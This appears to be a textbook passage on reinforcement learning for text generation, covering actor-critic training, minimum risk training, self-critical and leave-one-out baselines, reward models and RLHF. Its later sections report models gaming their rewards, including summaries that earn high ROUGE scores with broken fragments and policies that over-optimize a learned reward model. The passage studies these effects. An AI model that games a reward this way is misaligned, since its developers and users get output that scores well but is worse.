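**Penalty on the spread of values.** At each position, the critic gets a target only for the word that the actor sampled. Its values for the thousands of other words are extrapolations, and the actor's gradient uses them all. Without a penalty, the critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor almost never wrote. Because the actor rarely samples such a word, the critic seldom gets the evidence that would correct its value. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the values and their mean:

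$$C = \sum_a \Big(\hat Q(a; h) - \frac{1}{W} \sum_b \hat Q(b; h)\Big)^2$$

where $W$ is the size of the vocabulary. It pulls values towards the average unless the data give a reason for them to differ. The exact strength mattered little: coefficients from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ gave almost the same score.

Reward shaping gives each word a reward equal to the change in score it causes, $r_t = R(y_{1 \dots t}) - R(y_{1 \dots t-1})$. If the partial translations score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. These add up to the final score of 0.4, so the goal is unchanged. The critic no longer has to pass a single reward back through the sentence word by word.

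**Pretraining.** Before joint training, the actor goes through ordinary supervised training, and the critic then learns from samples produced by this fixed actor. Bahdanau and colleagues considered starting both from random weights "rather hopeless", because a random actor earns almost no reward and a random critic gives it useless values. They did not measure the effect of skipping either stage.

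**Likelihood term.** In some experiments, Bahdanau and colleagues added the cross-entropy gradient on the reference text, with a weight of 0.1. They had found that the actor tended to become deterministic, putting nearly all its probability on one word at each step, which made the gradient vanish, as the formula for the logits predicts. If the probabilities in the three-word example change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the gradient for the second word falls from 0.06 to 0.002, although that word still has the highest value. If it is also the reference word, the likelihood term adds about 0.1 to its gradient, which is enough to raise its probability again. They considered this a partial remedy and called for more work on the problem.

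### Results

Their first task was spelling correction. They took sentences from a large collection of news text, cut them to 10 or 30 characters, and replaced each character with a random one with probability 0.3 or 0.5. The data were so plentiful that no example appeared twice, which rules out overfitting. They compared full actor-critic training with REINFORCE-critic, which uses the sampled reward and takes only its baseline from the critic. The table gives the percentage of wrong characters, so lower is better:

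| Length, share replaced | Supervised | Actor-critic | REINFORCE-critic | Actor-critic with likelihood term | REINFORCE-critic with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.3 | 17.81 | 17.24 | 17.82 | 16.65 | 16.97 |
| 30, 0.3 | 18.40 | 17.31 | 18.16 | 17.10 | 17.47 |
| 10, 0.5 | 38.12 | 35.89 | 35.84 | 34.60 | 35.00 |
| 30, 0.5 | 40.87 | 37.00 | 37.60 | 36.36 | 36.60 |

Actor-critic training was better in three of the four settings without the likelihood term and in all four with it, but never by more than 0.9 points.

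For translation, the reward was a smoothed version of BLEU, which starts the n-gram counts at 1 so that a sentence without any matching four-word run does not score zero. Bahdanau and colleagues used two data sets: about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs from the IWSLT 2014 competition and more than 12 million English–French pairs from WMT14. They trained two German–English models, which differ in how they encode the source sentence. Each cell gives BLEU with greedy decoding, then with beam search:

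| Training | German–English, convolutional encoder | German–English, recurrent encoder | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.33 / 21.46 | 25.82 / 27.56 | 29.33 / 30.71 |
| REINFORCE, linear baseline | 20.92 / 21.35 | – | – |
| REINFORCE-critic | 22.24 / 22.58 | 27.42 / 27.75 | – |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 / 22.45 | 27.27 / 27.75 | – |
| REINFORCE-critic with likelihood term | – | 27.70 / 28.30 | 29.83 / 30.37 |
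| Actor-critic with likelihood term | – | 27.49 / 28.53 | 30.85 / 31.13 |

With the convolutional encoder, replacing REINFORCE's linear baseline with the critic improved the greedy decoding score by 1.3 points. The critic is a larger network than the linear baseline and also takes the reference as input. No experiment separates these two differences, so how much the reference contributed to the gain is unknown.

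As with MIXER, beam search reduced the gains. On English–French, actor-critic training added 1.5 points with greedy decoding but only 0.4 with beam search, and REINFORCE-critic with beam search scored below the supervised model.

### Baseline or replacement for the reward

Both methods use the same kind of critic. In the full actor-critic method, a wrong estimate from the critic biases the gradient, while in REINFORCE-critic it only adds noise, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled word. An average of the critic's values, weighted by the actor's probabilities, meets this condition. By the definition in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* quote, a value function used only as a baseline is not a critic, because no estimate is updated from another (bootstrapping).

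On the smaller translation data set, the unbiased method did slightly better with greedy decoding. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about which gradient estimate is more accurate, because actor-critic training fitted the training sentences much faster and then began to overfit, while the noisier REINFORCE updates fitted them slowly and generalized better. With only 153,000 sentence pairs, noise can help by keeping the model from memorizing them. On the spelling task and the English–French data, where overfitting was less of a danger, the full actor-critic method mostly did better.

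This explanation fits the results, but the critic also received the actor's internal states as an extra input in the spelling and English–French experiments, and not in the German–English ones. Better information should help the full method more than the other method, because critic errors bias its gradient. The amount of data and the quality of the critic may both have contributed. The English–French result also comes from a single comparison, and most of the differences between the two methods in the other experiments are well under a point.

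The critic also adds a second network about as large as the actor, which needs its own pretraining and has several settings that can ruin the training. Bahdanau and colleagues themselves pointed to a simpler option that needs no critic, REINFORCE with a baseline computed from several samples. Wu and colleagues at Google had used it in 2016 to improve a very strong translation system. RLHF nevertheless returned to a learned critic with PPO.

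## Comparing a sample with the model's other outputs: minimum risk training and SCST

The simplest way to estimate the usual reward for a model's outputs on a given input is to sample more outputs for that input and score them. Their rewards can serve as the baseline, so there is no need to train a second network to predict it. Training then makes a sample more probable if it scores better than the other outputs and less probable if it scores worse.

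The methods differ in what they compare each output's score with. Minimum risk training (MRT) uses a weighted average score over a sampled set, self-critical sequence training (SCST) uses the greedy output's score, and the leave-one-out baseline uses the mean score of the other samples.

### Minimum risk training

Risk is the statistical term for expected loss. If the loss is the negative of the reward, minimizing risk means maximizing expected reward, as REINFORCE does. Researchers had long trained translation systems this way before neural networks became dominant. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) smoothed the count of translation errors so that it had a usable gradient. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2015) adapted the approach to neural networks.

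The exact risk is a sum over all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues replaced it with a sum over a small set $S$. The set starts with the reference translation. The model then samples up to 100 translations of the same sentence, and the algorithm discards duplicates. Within the set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\tilde J(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,R(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

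Here $\alpha$ is a sharpness parameter, not a learning rate. With the set held fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla \tilde J = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar R = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,R(y)$$

This has the form of REINFORCE with $\bar R$, the weighted average reward of the set, as the baseline.

Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidate translations, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A poor model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.50. With $\alpha = 1$, the factors $Q(y)(R(y) - \bar R)$ are 0.10, −0.10 and 0. Training therefore shifts probability from the second translation to the first. A model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.83.

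#### What the contrast does

The factors add up to zero for every sampled set, as they do in the example. At the first token, where all the outputs share the same prefix, this cancels the $p$ terms in the logit gradients $\mathbf{1}_a - p$, so the update leaves the logits of all unsampled tokens unchanged. REINFORCE with a single successful sample instead lowers the logits of all the other tokens, including good ones that the model has never tried. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suggest that this contrast may speed up learning.

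#### The sharpness parameter

Two reasonable translations can have very different probabilities, such as $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-15}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the more probable one gets nearly all the weight in $Q$, so the comparison between them has almost no effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it gets ten times the weight of the other, and with $\alpha = 0.005$ only 12% more.

Shen and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.005$ worked best on their validation data. A value of 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, and 0.0001 also did worse. Choshen and colleagues explain that a small $\alpha$ gives more weight to improbable outputs, which may help learning, but $\alpha$ also multiplies the whole gradient, so the gradient vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

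### Results in translation

Shen and colleagues started from a supervised model and used sentence-level BLEU as the reward. On five Chinese–English test sets, MRT raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points. The gains were much smaller on English–French (29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (16.45 to 18.02). They suggest this is because the Chinese–English data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese differs more from English in structure than French and German do.

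Two people also compared Chinese-to-English translations of 100 sentences without knowing which model produced each one. They preferred MRT for about 54% of the sentences and the supervised model for about 23%, and judged the rest equal. So readers could see at least part of the improvement that BLEU measured.

Using more samples raised scores up to about 100 samples, with little improvement beyond that. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) kept the sharpness of 0.005 but used only 20 samples.

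Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) tested the method on stronger models in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They raised each output's probability to the power $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the output, so a 20-token translation has a sharpness of 0.05. They also added a cross-entropy term. They generated the set, usually of 16 outputs, by beam search, which gave better results than sampling at every set size they tried.

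On German–English, the supervised model scored 31.78 BLEU. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of the reference token, raised this to 32.23, and MRT raised it to 32.84. These scores are averages over five runs with standard deviations of about 0.1, so MRT's gain of 0.6 points over label smoothing is small but reliable. Four other losses that compare whole outputs scored between 32.55 and 32.71, so the exact form of the comparison made little difference. MRT added more, 2.75 points, when it started from a weaker recurrent network. MIXER and actor-critic training also improved weaker models more.

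Edunov and colleagues also tested some of the choices behind these results, using sets of five outputs:

- **Starting point.** MRT added 0.64 points to a model trained with label smoothing but only 0.33 to one trained without it. They attribute this to the less sharply peaked probabilities of the first model.
- **Fresh outputs.** Generating all the sets once, before training, made training 26 times faster but lowered BLEU from 32.85 to 32.44. A model can soon learn to tell a fixed set of outputs apart, after which the set has little left to teach it.
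- **Cross-entropy term.** Without this term, BLEU was 32.45, so the whole-output loss alone gave less than half of the gain.

Unlike Shen and colleagues, they left the reference translation out of the set, because including it could destabilize training. With the reference included, the model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything, while still ranking the reference slightly higher. This can happen because $Q$ depends only on ratios of probabilities, so $\tilde J$ does not change if the probabilities of all outputs in the set fall by the same factor.

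### Why MRT does not maximize expected reward

Although MRT starts from the expected reward, rescaling the probabilities within a sampled set changes the objective. Choshen and colleagues prove this with an example that has three outcomes and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

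The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With two samples per update and $\alpha = 1$, the average MRT update raises $\theta$ when it is below about 0.295 and lowers it when it is above, so MRT with small enough steps settles near that value from any starting point above zero.

The error arises because the gradient formula treats the sampled set as fixed, although changing $\theta$ also changes which sets the model is likely to draw. At $\theta = 0.25$, for example, the two samples are identical 47% of the time and contribute nothing. The updates from the remaining pairs do not average to zero, which they would have to do at the true optimum. Maximizing the average of $\tilde J$ over all possible sets does not solve the problem either, because that average peaks at about 0.32. The objective would equal the expected reward if the set contained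 every possible output once and $\alpha$ were 1, but practical systems are far from meeting either condition.

In the proof's example, MRT settles at an expected reward of 0.5605, which is 0.002 below the optimum of 0.5625, so the proof does not show that the error is large. Choshen and colleagues point out that a different parameterization could put the two solutions arbitrarily far apart, but this would change only the distance between their parameters and leave both rewards the same.

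They also simulated the choice of a single token from a realistic vocabulary, with $\alpha = 0.005$ and 20 samples. MRT made the best token the most probable if it started as the second most probable, but had difficulty if it started third or lower. REINFORCE behaved much the same way, so in these simulations the theoretical flaw mattered less than the difficulty of sampling the right token. MRT remained in use for translation, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses it to analyze the metrics that serve as rewards.

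### Self-critical sequence training

SCST compares each sample with only one other output. For each image, Rennie and colleagues sample a caption $y$, generate the greedy caption $\hat y$, and use its reward $R(\hat y)$ as the baseline. The update is otherwise the same as in REINFORCE, with $R(y) - R(\hat y)$ as the weight on every word.

Suppose the greedy caption for a photograph is "a dog in a field", with a CIDEr score of 0.9, and the sampled caption is "a dog catches a frisbee", with a score of 1.3. The difference is 0.4. Suppose also that the only possible words after "a dog" are "in", "catches" and "with", and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the third word is then 0.4 × (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) = (0.20, −0.28, 0.08). Subtracting this gradient from the logits raises the probability of "catches" from 0.30 to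 about 0.40.

If the model instead samples "a dog with a ball", which scores 0.6, the difference is −0.3 and the update makes "with" less likely. If it samples the greedy caption, the difference is zero and the probabilities don't change.

The greedy caption depends on the image and the parameters but not on the sample, so this baseline adds no bias. It requires one extra generation per image but no additional network to train. ReMax later used the same baseline in RLHF.

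SCST still maximizes the expected reward of sampled captions, because an unbiased baseline does not change what training maximizes on average. Rennie and colleagues write that SCST forces the model to improve under greedy decoding, the method it uses after training. Greedy decoding did improve greatly, but their results suggest that this was not specific to SCST, since it came close to beam search after all three kinds of reinforcement learning. Beam search added 3.1 CIDEr points to the simpler supervised model, nothing after SCST, and only 0.1 to 0.3 points to attention models trained with a learned baseline or without any baseline.

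#### Results on image captions

On the simpler model, SCST reached a CIDEr score of 106.3 (again multiplied by 100), compared with 104.9 for MIXER and 90.9 for supervised training. The supervised stage already included scheduled sampling (for up to a quarter of the input words), so SCST's 15-point gain over supervised training was in addition to any benefit from that method.

For attention models, SCST averaged 113.8 over four random seeds, compared with 113.2 for REINFORCE with a learned baseline and 110.4 without one. Its lead over the learned baseline is only 0.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. SCST's main practical advantage is that it doesn't require training a baseline.

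A combination of four attention models trained with SCST raised the best CIDEr score on the captioning data set's official leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. Little of this rise is due to the greedy baseline itself. On the offline test set, with greedy decoding, combinations of four models scored 116.8 when trained with SCST, 116.6 when trained with a learned baseline, and 102.0 when trained with supervised learning.

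SCST generally had lower gradient variance than training with a learned baseline, but its variance was much higher in the first epoch. At that stage, most sampled captions score well below the greedy one. SCST's baseline, the greedy caption's score, is therefore far above the average reward, whereas a learned baseline stays close to it. As a result, nearly every SCST update lowers the probability of the sampled caption.

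#### Baselines for each word

In the frisbee example, SCST gives all five words the same credit of 0.4, although the sampled caption departs from the greedy one only at "catches". Rennie and colleagues tried two refinements.

The time-dependent variant gives each word its own baseline, which is the reward from keeping the sampled words before it and completing the caption greedily. Since this baseline does not depend on the current word or later ones, it does not bias the gradient estimate. The second variant, "True" SCST, also replaces the reward of the sampled caption. The new reward comes from keeping the sampled words through the current one, and possibly a few more, and completing the rest greedily.

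Suppose the greedy completion of "a dog catches" is "a frisbee", and the second variant samples no words beyond the current one. The words then receive the following credit:

| Method | a | dog | catches | a | frisbee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Time-dependent SCST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "True" SCST | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The method in the last row identifies the word that made the difference, but it is somewhat biased because it measures a word's value under greedy completion, while the objective assumes sampling. Both variants also need a greedy completion at every position, or about ten for a typical caption.

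Neither brought a significant gain on captions, but Rennie and colleagues still expected both to help on other tasks. That is plausible for tasks with longer outputs, where a single difference in reward applies to many more words.

### The mean of the other samples

The greedy output is only one possible comparison. If the model samples $K$ outputs for an input, each can have the average reward of the others as its baseline:

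$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} R(y_j)$$

This is the leave-one-out baseline. It adds no bias because the samples are independent and $b_k$ leaves out the reward of $y_k$. If four samples receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other three rewards average 1/3 for each successful sample and 2/3 for each failed one, so their advantages are 2/3 and −2/3 respectively.

Subtracting the mean of all four rewards, which is 1/2, gives advantages of 1/2 and −1/2. In general,

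$$R(y_k) - b_k = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big(R(y_k) - \bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is now the plain average of all $K$ rewards. Including a sample's own reward in the baseline therefore shrinks the gradient by the factor $(K-1)/K$ but leaves its direction unchanged. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the first version for language models, and GRPO starts from the second.

The baseline goes back at least to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende on models with hidden random variables. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, argued for using it whenever a model produces structured outputs. The usual practice was to draw one sample for each of many inputs. Drawing several samples per input saves computation, because the part of the network that reads the input runs only once for all of them. Kool and colleagues tested this on the traveling salesman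 problem, in which a network writes out a short round trip through 20 points as a sequence. Drawing several samples per input reached the same performance with less data than drawing single samples with either a batch average or the greedy tour as the baseline.

#### Greedy output or other samples

A short calculation shows when each baseline is less noisy. Suppose the rewards for an input have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the greedy output earns $g$. The mean squared advantage is

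$$\sigma^2 + (g - \mu)^2 \;\text{ with the greedy baseline}, \qquad \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K-1} \;\text{ with leave-one-out}$$

The greedy baseline has a systematic error because greedy outputs usually score above the average sample. The leave-one-out baseline has a random error that shrinks as $K$ grows. If sample scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the greedy output scores 0.3 above their mean, the greedy baseline adds 0.09 to the variance of 0.16. A leave-one-out baseline adds more than that with one other sample (0.16) and less with four (0.04).

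Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, found the same order in captioning. He drew five captions per image for both methods, so only the baseline differed. The CIDEr scores were:

| Model | SCST | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model without attention | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Attention model of Rennie and colleagues | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown, a later attention model | 122.7 | 123.9 |
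| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

With longer training and larger batches, UpDown averaged 127.3 over five seeds with SCST and 127.9 with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out scored higher with every seed, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. It also had lower gradient variance throughout training and was slightly faster, because it needs no greedy caption. When Luo replaced the greedy caption with a single extra sample, the score for UpDown fell from 122.7 to 122.1. Comparing with the model's other samples therefore works better than comparing with the greedy caption only if there are enough samples.

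#### Duplicate samples

Samples from a confident model are often identical. If one output for an input has a probability of 0.9, four independent samples will all be that output 66% of the time. When this happens, the input contributes nothing to the gradient.

Sampling without replacement avoids such copies, but it makes the samples dependent, so the simple average of the others is no longer a valid baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement*, derived an unbiased gradient estimate for this case that includes a baseline and needs no additional model evaluations. MRT also discards duplicates, but its gradient is biased because its rescaled probabilities do not correct for how the set was drawn.

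## From automatic metrics to rewards learned from human judgments

A better baseline helps a model reach a higher reward, but the quality of the text is limited by how well the reward measures it. BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr only approximate what readers want, so training can raise any of these scores without improving the text.

### When the metric rises and quality does not

Rennie and colleagues trained a version of the same captioning model on each of four metrics and scored every version on all four. One metric was METEOR, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

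| Training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Then on CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Then on BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Then on ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Then on METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, but training on METEOR raised METEOR and lowered the other three. The METEOR-trained model scored just 0.4 points higher on METEOR than the CIDEr-trained one, and 26 points lower on CIDEr.

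Ranzato and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they trained models to write headlines. The supervised model scored 8.16 BLEU, MIXER trained on BLEU scored 9.32, and MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80. The last score is probably low because superfluous words lower BLEU but not their version of ROUGE-2.

When two metrics disagree, only human readers can settle which better reflects translation quality. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reports human ratings of a model's English–French translations before and after reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences. GLEU is the smaller of two fractions, the share of the output's n-grams found in the reference and the share of the reference's n-grams found in the output.

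Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. Human translations were rated 4.82. Wu and colleagues point out that 500 sentences may be too few to detect a difference, that people may not notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU points, and that BLEU may not match perceived quality. Because of these doubts, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

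In summarization, readers found the text clearly worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the SCST method with ROUGE-L as the reward, which scores the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Five people then rated the summaries of each of 100 news articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
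|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summaries with the highest ROUGE scores often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words a summary shares with the reference summary, which also contains "Lewis Hamilton has" and "race".

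Adding the cross-entropy loss preserved about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and produced the summaries that readers liked best. This loss discourages fragments because raising the probability of human-written sentences leaves less for broken ones. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose.

Metric gains are not always empty. Readers did prefer the Chinese–English translations that minimum risk training produced.

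### Human ratings of translations

Human ratings could replace the metric, but people are inconsistent, and reinforcement learning needs far more scores than they can supply. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, studied the inconsistency without human raters. They treated each translation's sentence-level BLEU score as its true quality and distorted it in ways that imitate human ratings.

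Nguyen and colleagues first tried the actor-critic method of Bahdanau and colleagues, in which the critic estimates a value for every candidate word, but could not get reasonable results. That critic was given the reference translation and a reward after every word, and a person who rates a finished translation provides neither. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a critic that estimates only the value of each prefix, as a baseline for the rating.

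With undistorted scores and one rated translation per sentence, sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.8 points on German–English and 1.1 on Chinese–English. The distortions had different effects:

- **Coarse scales.** Rounding the scores to six or more levels did no harm. Even with only two levels, like a thumbs up or down, the models improved by at least a point.
- **Harsh or generous raters.** Nguyen and colleagues raised each score to a power. Most settings preserved at least 90% of the gain. The harshest setting, the fourth power, turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008 and cut the gain on Chinese–English by 35%.
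- **Disagreement.** In real ratings of 7,200 translations, one with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Random noise of this size cut the gains by about 30%.

These errors are fairly benign because rounding and harshness never rank a worse translation above a better one, and random noise averages out over many ratings. A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for longer translations, would not average out, but the simulation did not include one.

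Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, worked with real raters. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an e-commerce site had failed, apparently because the ratings were unreliable. They therefore compared two ways of asking. Sixteen people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each of 400 pairs. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance:

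| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | – |
| The same, for the most consistent raters only | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| BLEU after reinforcement learning (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing pairs than when giving ratings, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings, however, let researchers correct for a rater who gave everything low marks.

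To get enough scores, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a network to predict the human judgments and used its predictions as the reward. This worked better than learning directly from the 800 rated translations, which gave 27.5 BLEU, because the network could score any number of new translations. They also trained the network on 90,000 translations from other subject areas, using BLEU scores in place of human ratings, so the human judgments may not account for the whole gain. Training on reference translations from the same subject area would have added as many as 7 BLEU points.

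They also made the translation model sample cautiously, so that its translations would stay similar to those the network had learned to score. Outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on became a central problem in RLHF.

### The reward model and its loss

The reward model in RLHF reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a number $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. People usually supply comparisons, which contain no numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

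$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how likely each is to win. Training minimizes the cross-entropy of the actual choices:

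$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the output that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person chooses A and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if the person chooses B. If the person chooses B, the derivative of the loss is 0.69 with respect to A's score and −0.69 with respect to B's. A gradient descent step of size 0.5 applied directly to the scores would lower A's to 0.855 and raise B's to 0.745, which raises the predicted probability of choosing B from 0.31 to 0.47.

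The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all outputs for one prompt does not change the loss, so a score has no meaning on its own and scores for different prompts are not comparable. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, because a prompt-dependent baseline removes any such constant.

### From simulated robots to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss to train programs for simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time:

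1. The policy acted, and a policy gradient method trained it to raise the predicted reward.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
3. The reward model learned from all the comparisons so far.

The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those scores. Since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the choice is clear, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the answers were random. This keeps the predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%, which limits the influence of a single careless answer.

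With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, results on Atari games were more mixed. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on exact numerical rewards, whose scale varied widely. Kreutzer and colleagues had found ratings more useful than comparisons, but they used a five-point scale and adjusted the ratings for each rater. Which form of feedback works better therefore seems to depend on how consistent the numbers are.

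Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked poorly. As the policy improved, it reached situations that were not in the reward model's training data. In Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue texts in a positive or descriptive style. For summarization they used 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The labelers liked these summaries but may have judged them by simple rules of thumb.

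In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took more care over the labels by training their labelers, answering their questions and checking their work. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

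The reward model started as a copy of the supervised summarizer, with a new output layer that produces a single number. PPO then trained the summarizer to raise that number. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, the rate was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

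The learned reward replaces BLEU or ROUGE in the algorithm and, like them, gives one score to each finished output. However, it does not require a reference text, so the model can train on any prompt. A reward model can also give a better summary a higher score than the one a person wrote, whereas no summary can get a higher ROUGE score than a copy of the reference.

### Over-optimizing the reward model

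A reward model still only approximates human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early version of their reward model, allowing each to move further from the supervised model than the last. Predicted quality kept rising, but human preference rose at first and then fell, and eventually people preferred the summaries with lower predicted scores.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE as the score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE matched the labelers' choice about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

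One flaw in the reward model was a bias towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias may matter little when a model's summaries are all about equally long, but training the model to maximize the reward systematically pushes it towards longer ones.

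Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied the effect using a stronger reward model in place of human judges. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, they found it in both reinforcement learning and best-of-$N$ selection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between predicted and true reward grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

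Not every reward model error causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every output by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyzes which errors do cause one, comparing a reward model that reverses the order of the best outputs with one that reverses the order of the worst.

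Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model gets the order of one tenth of the outputs backwards. Best-of-$N$ selection then produces the following average quality:

| $N$ | Order of the best tenth reversed | Order of the worst tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

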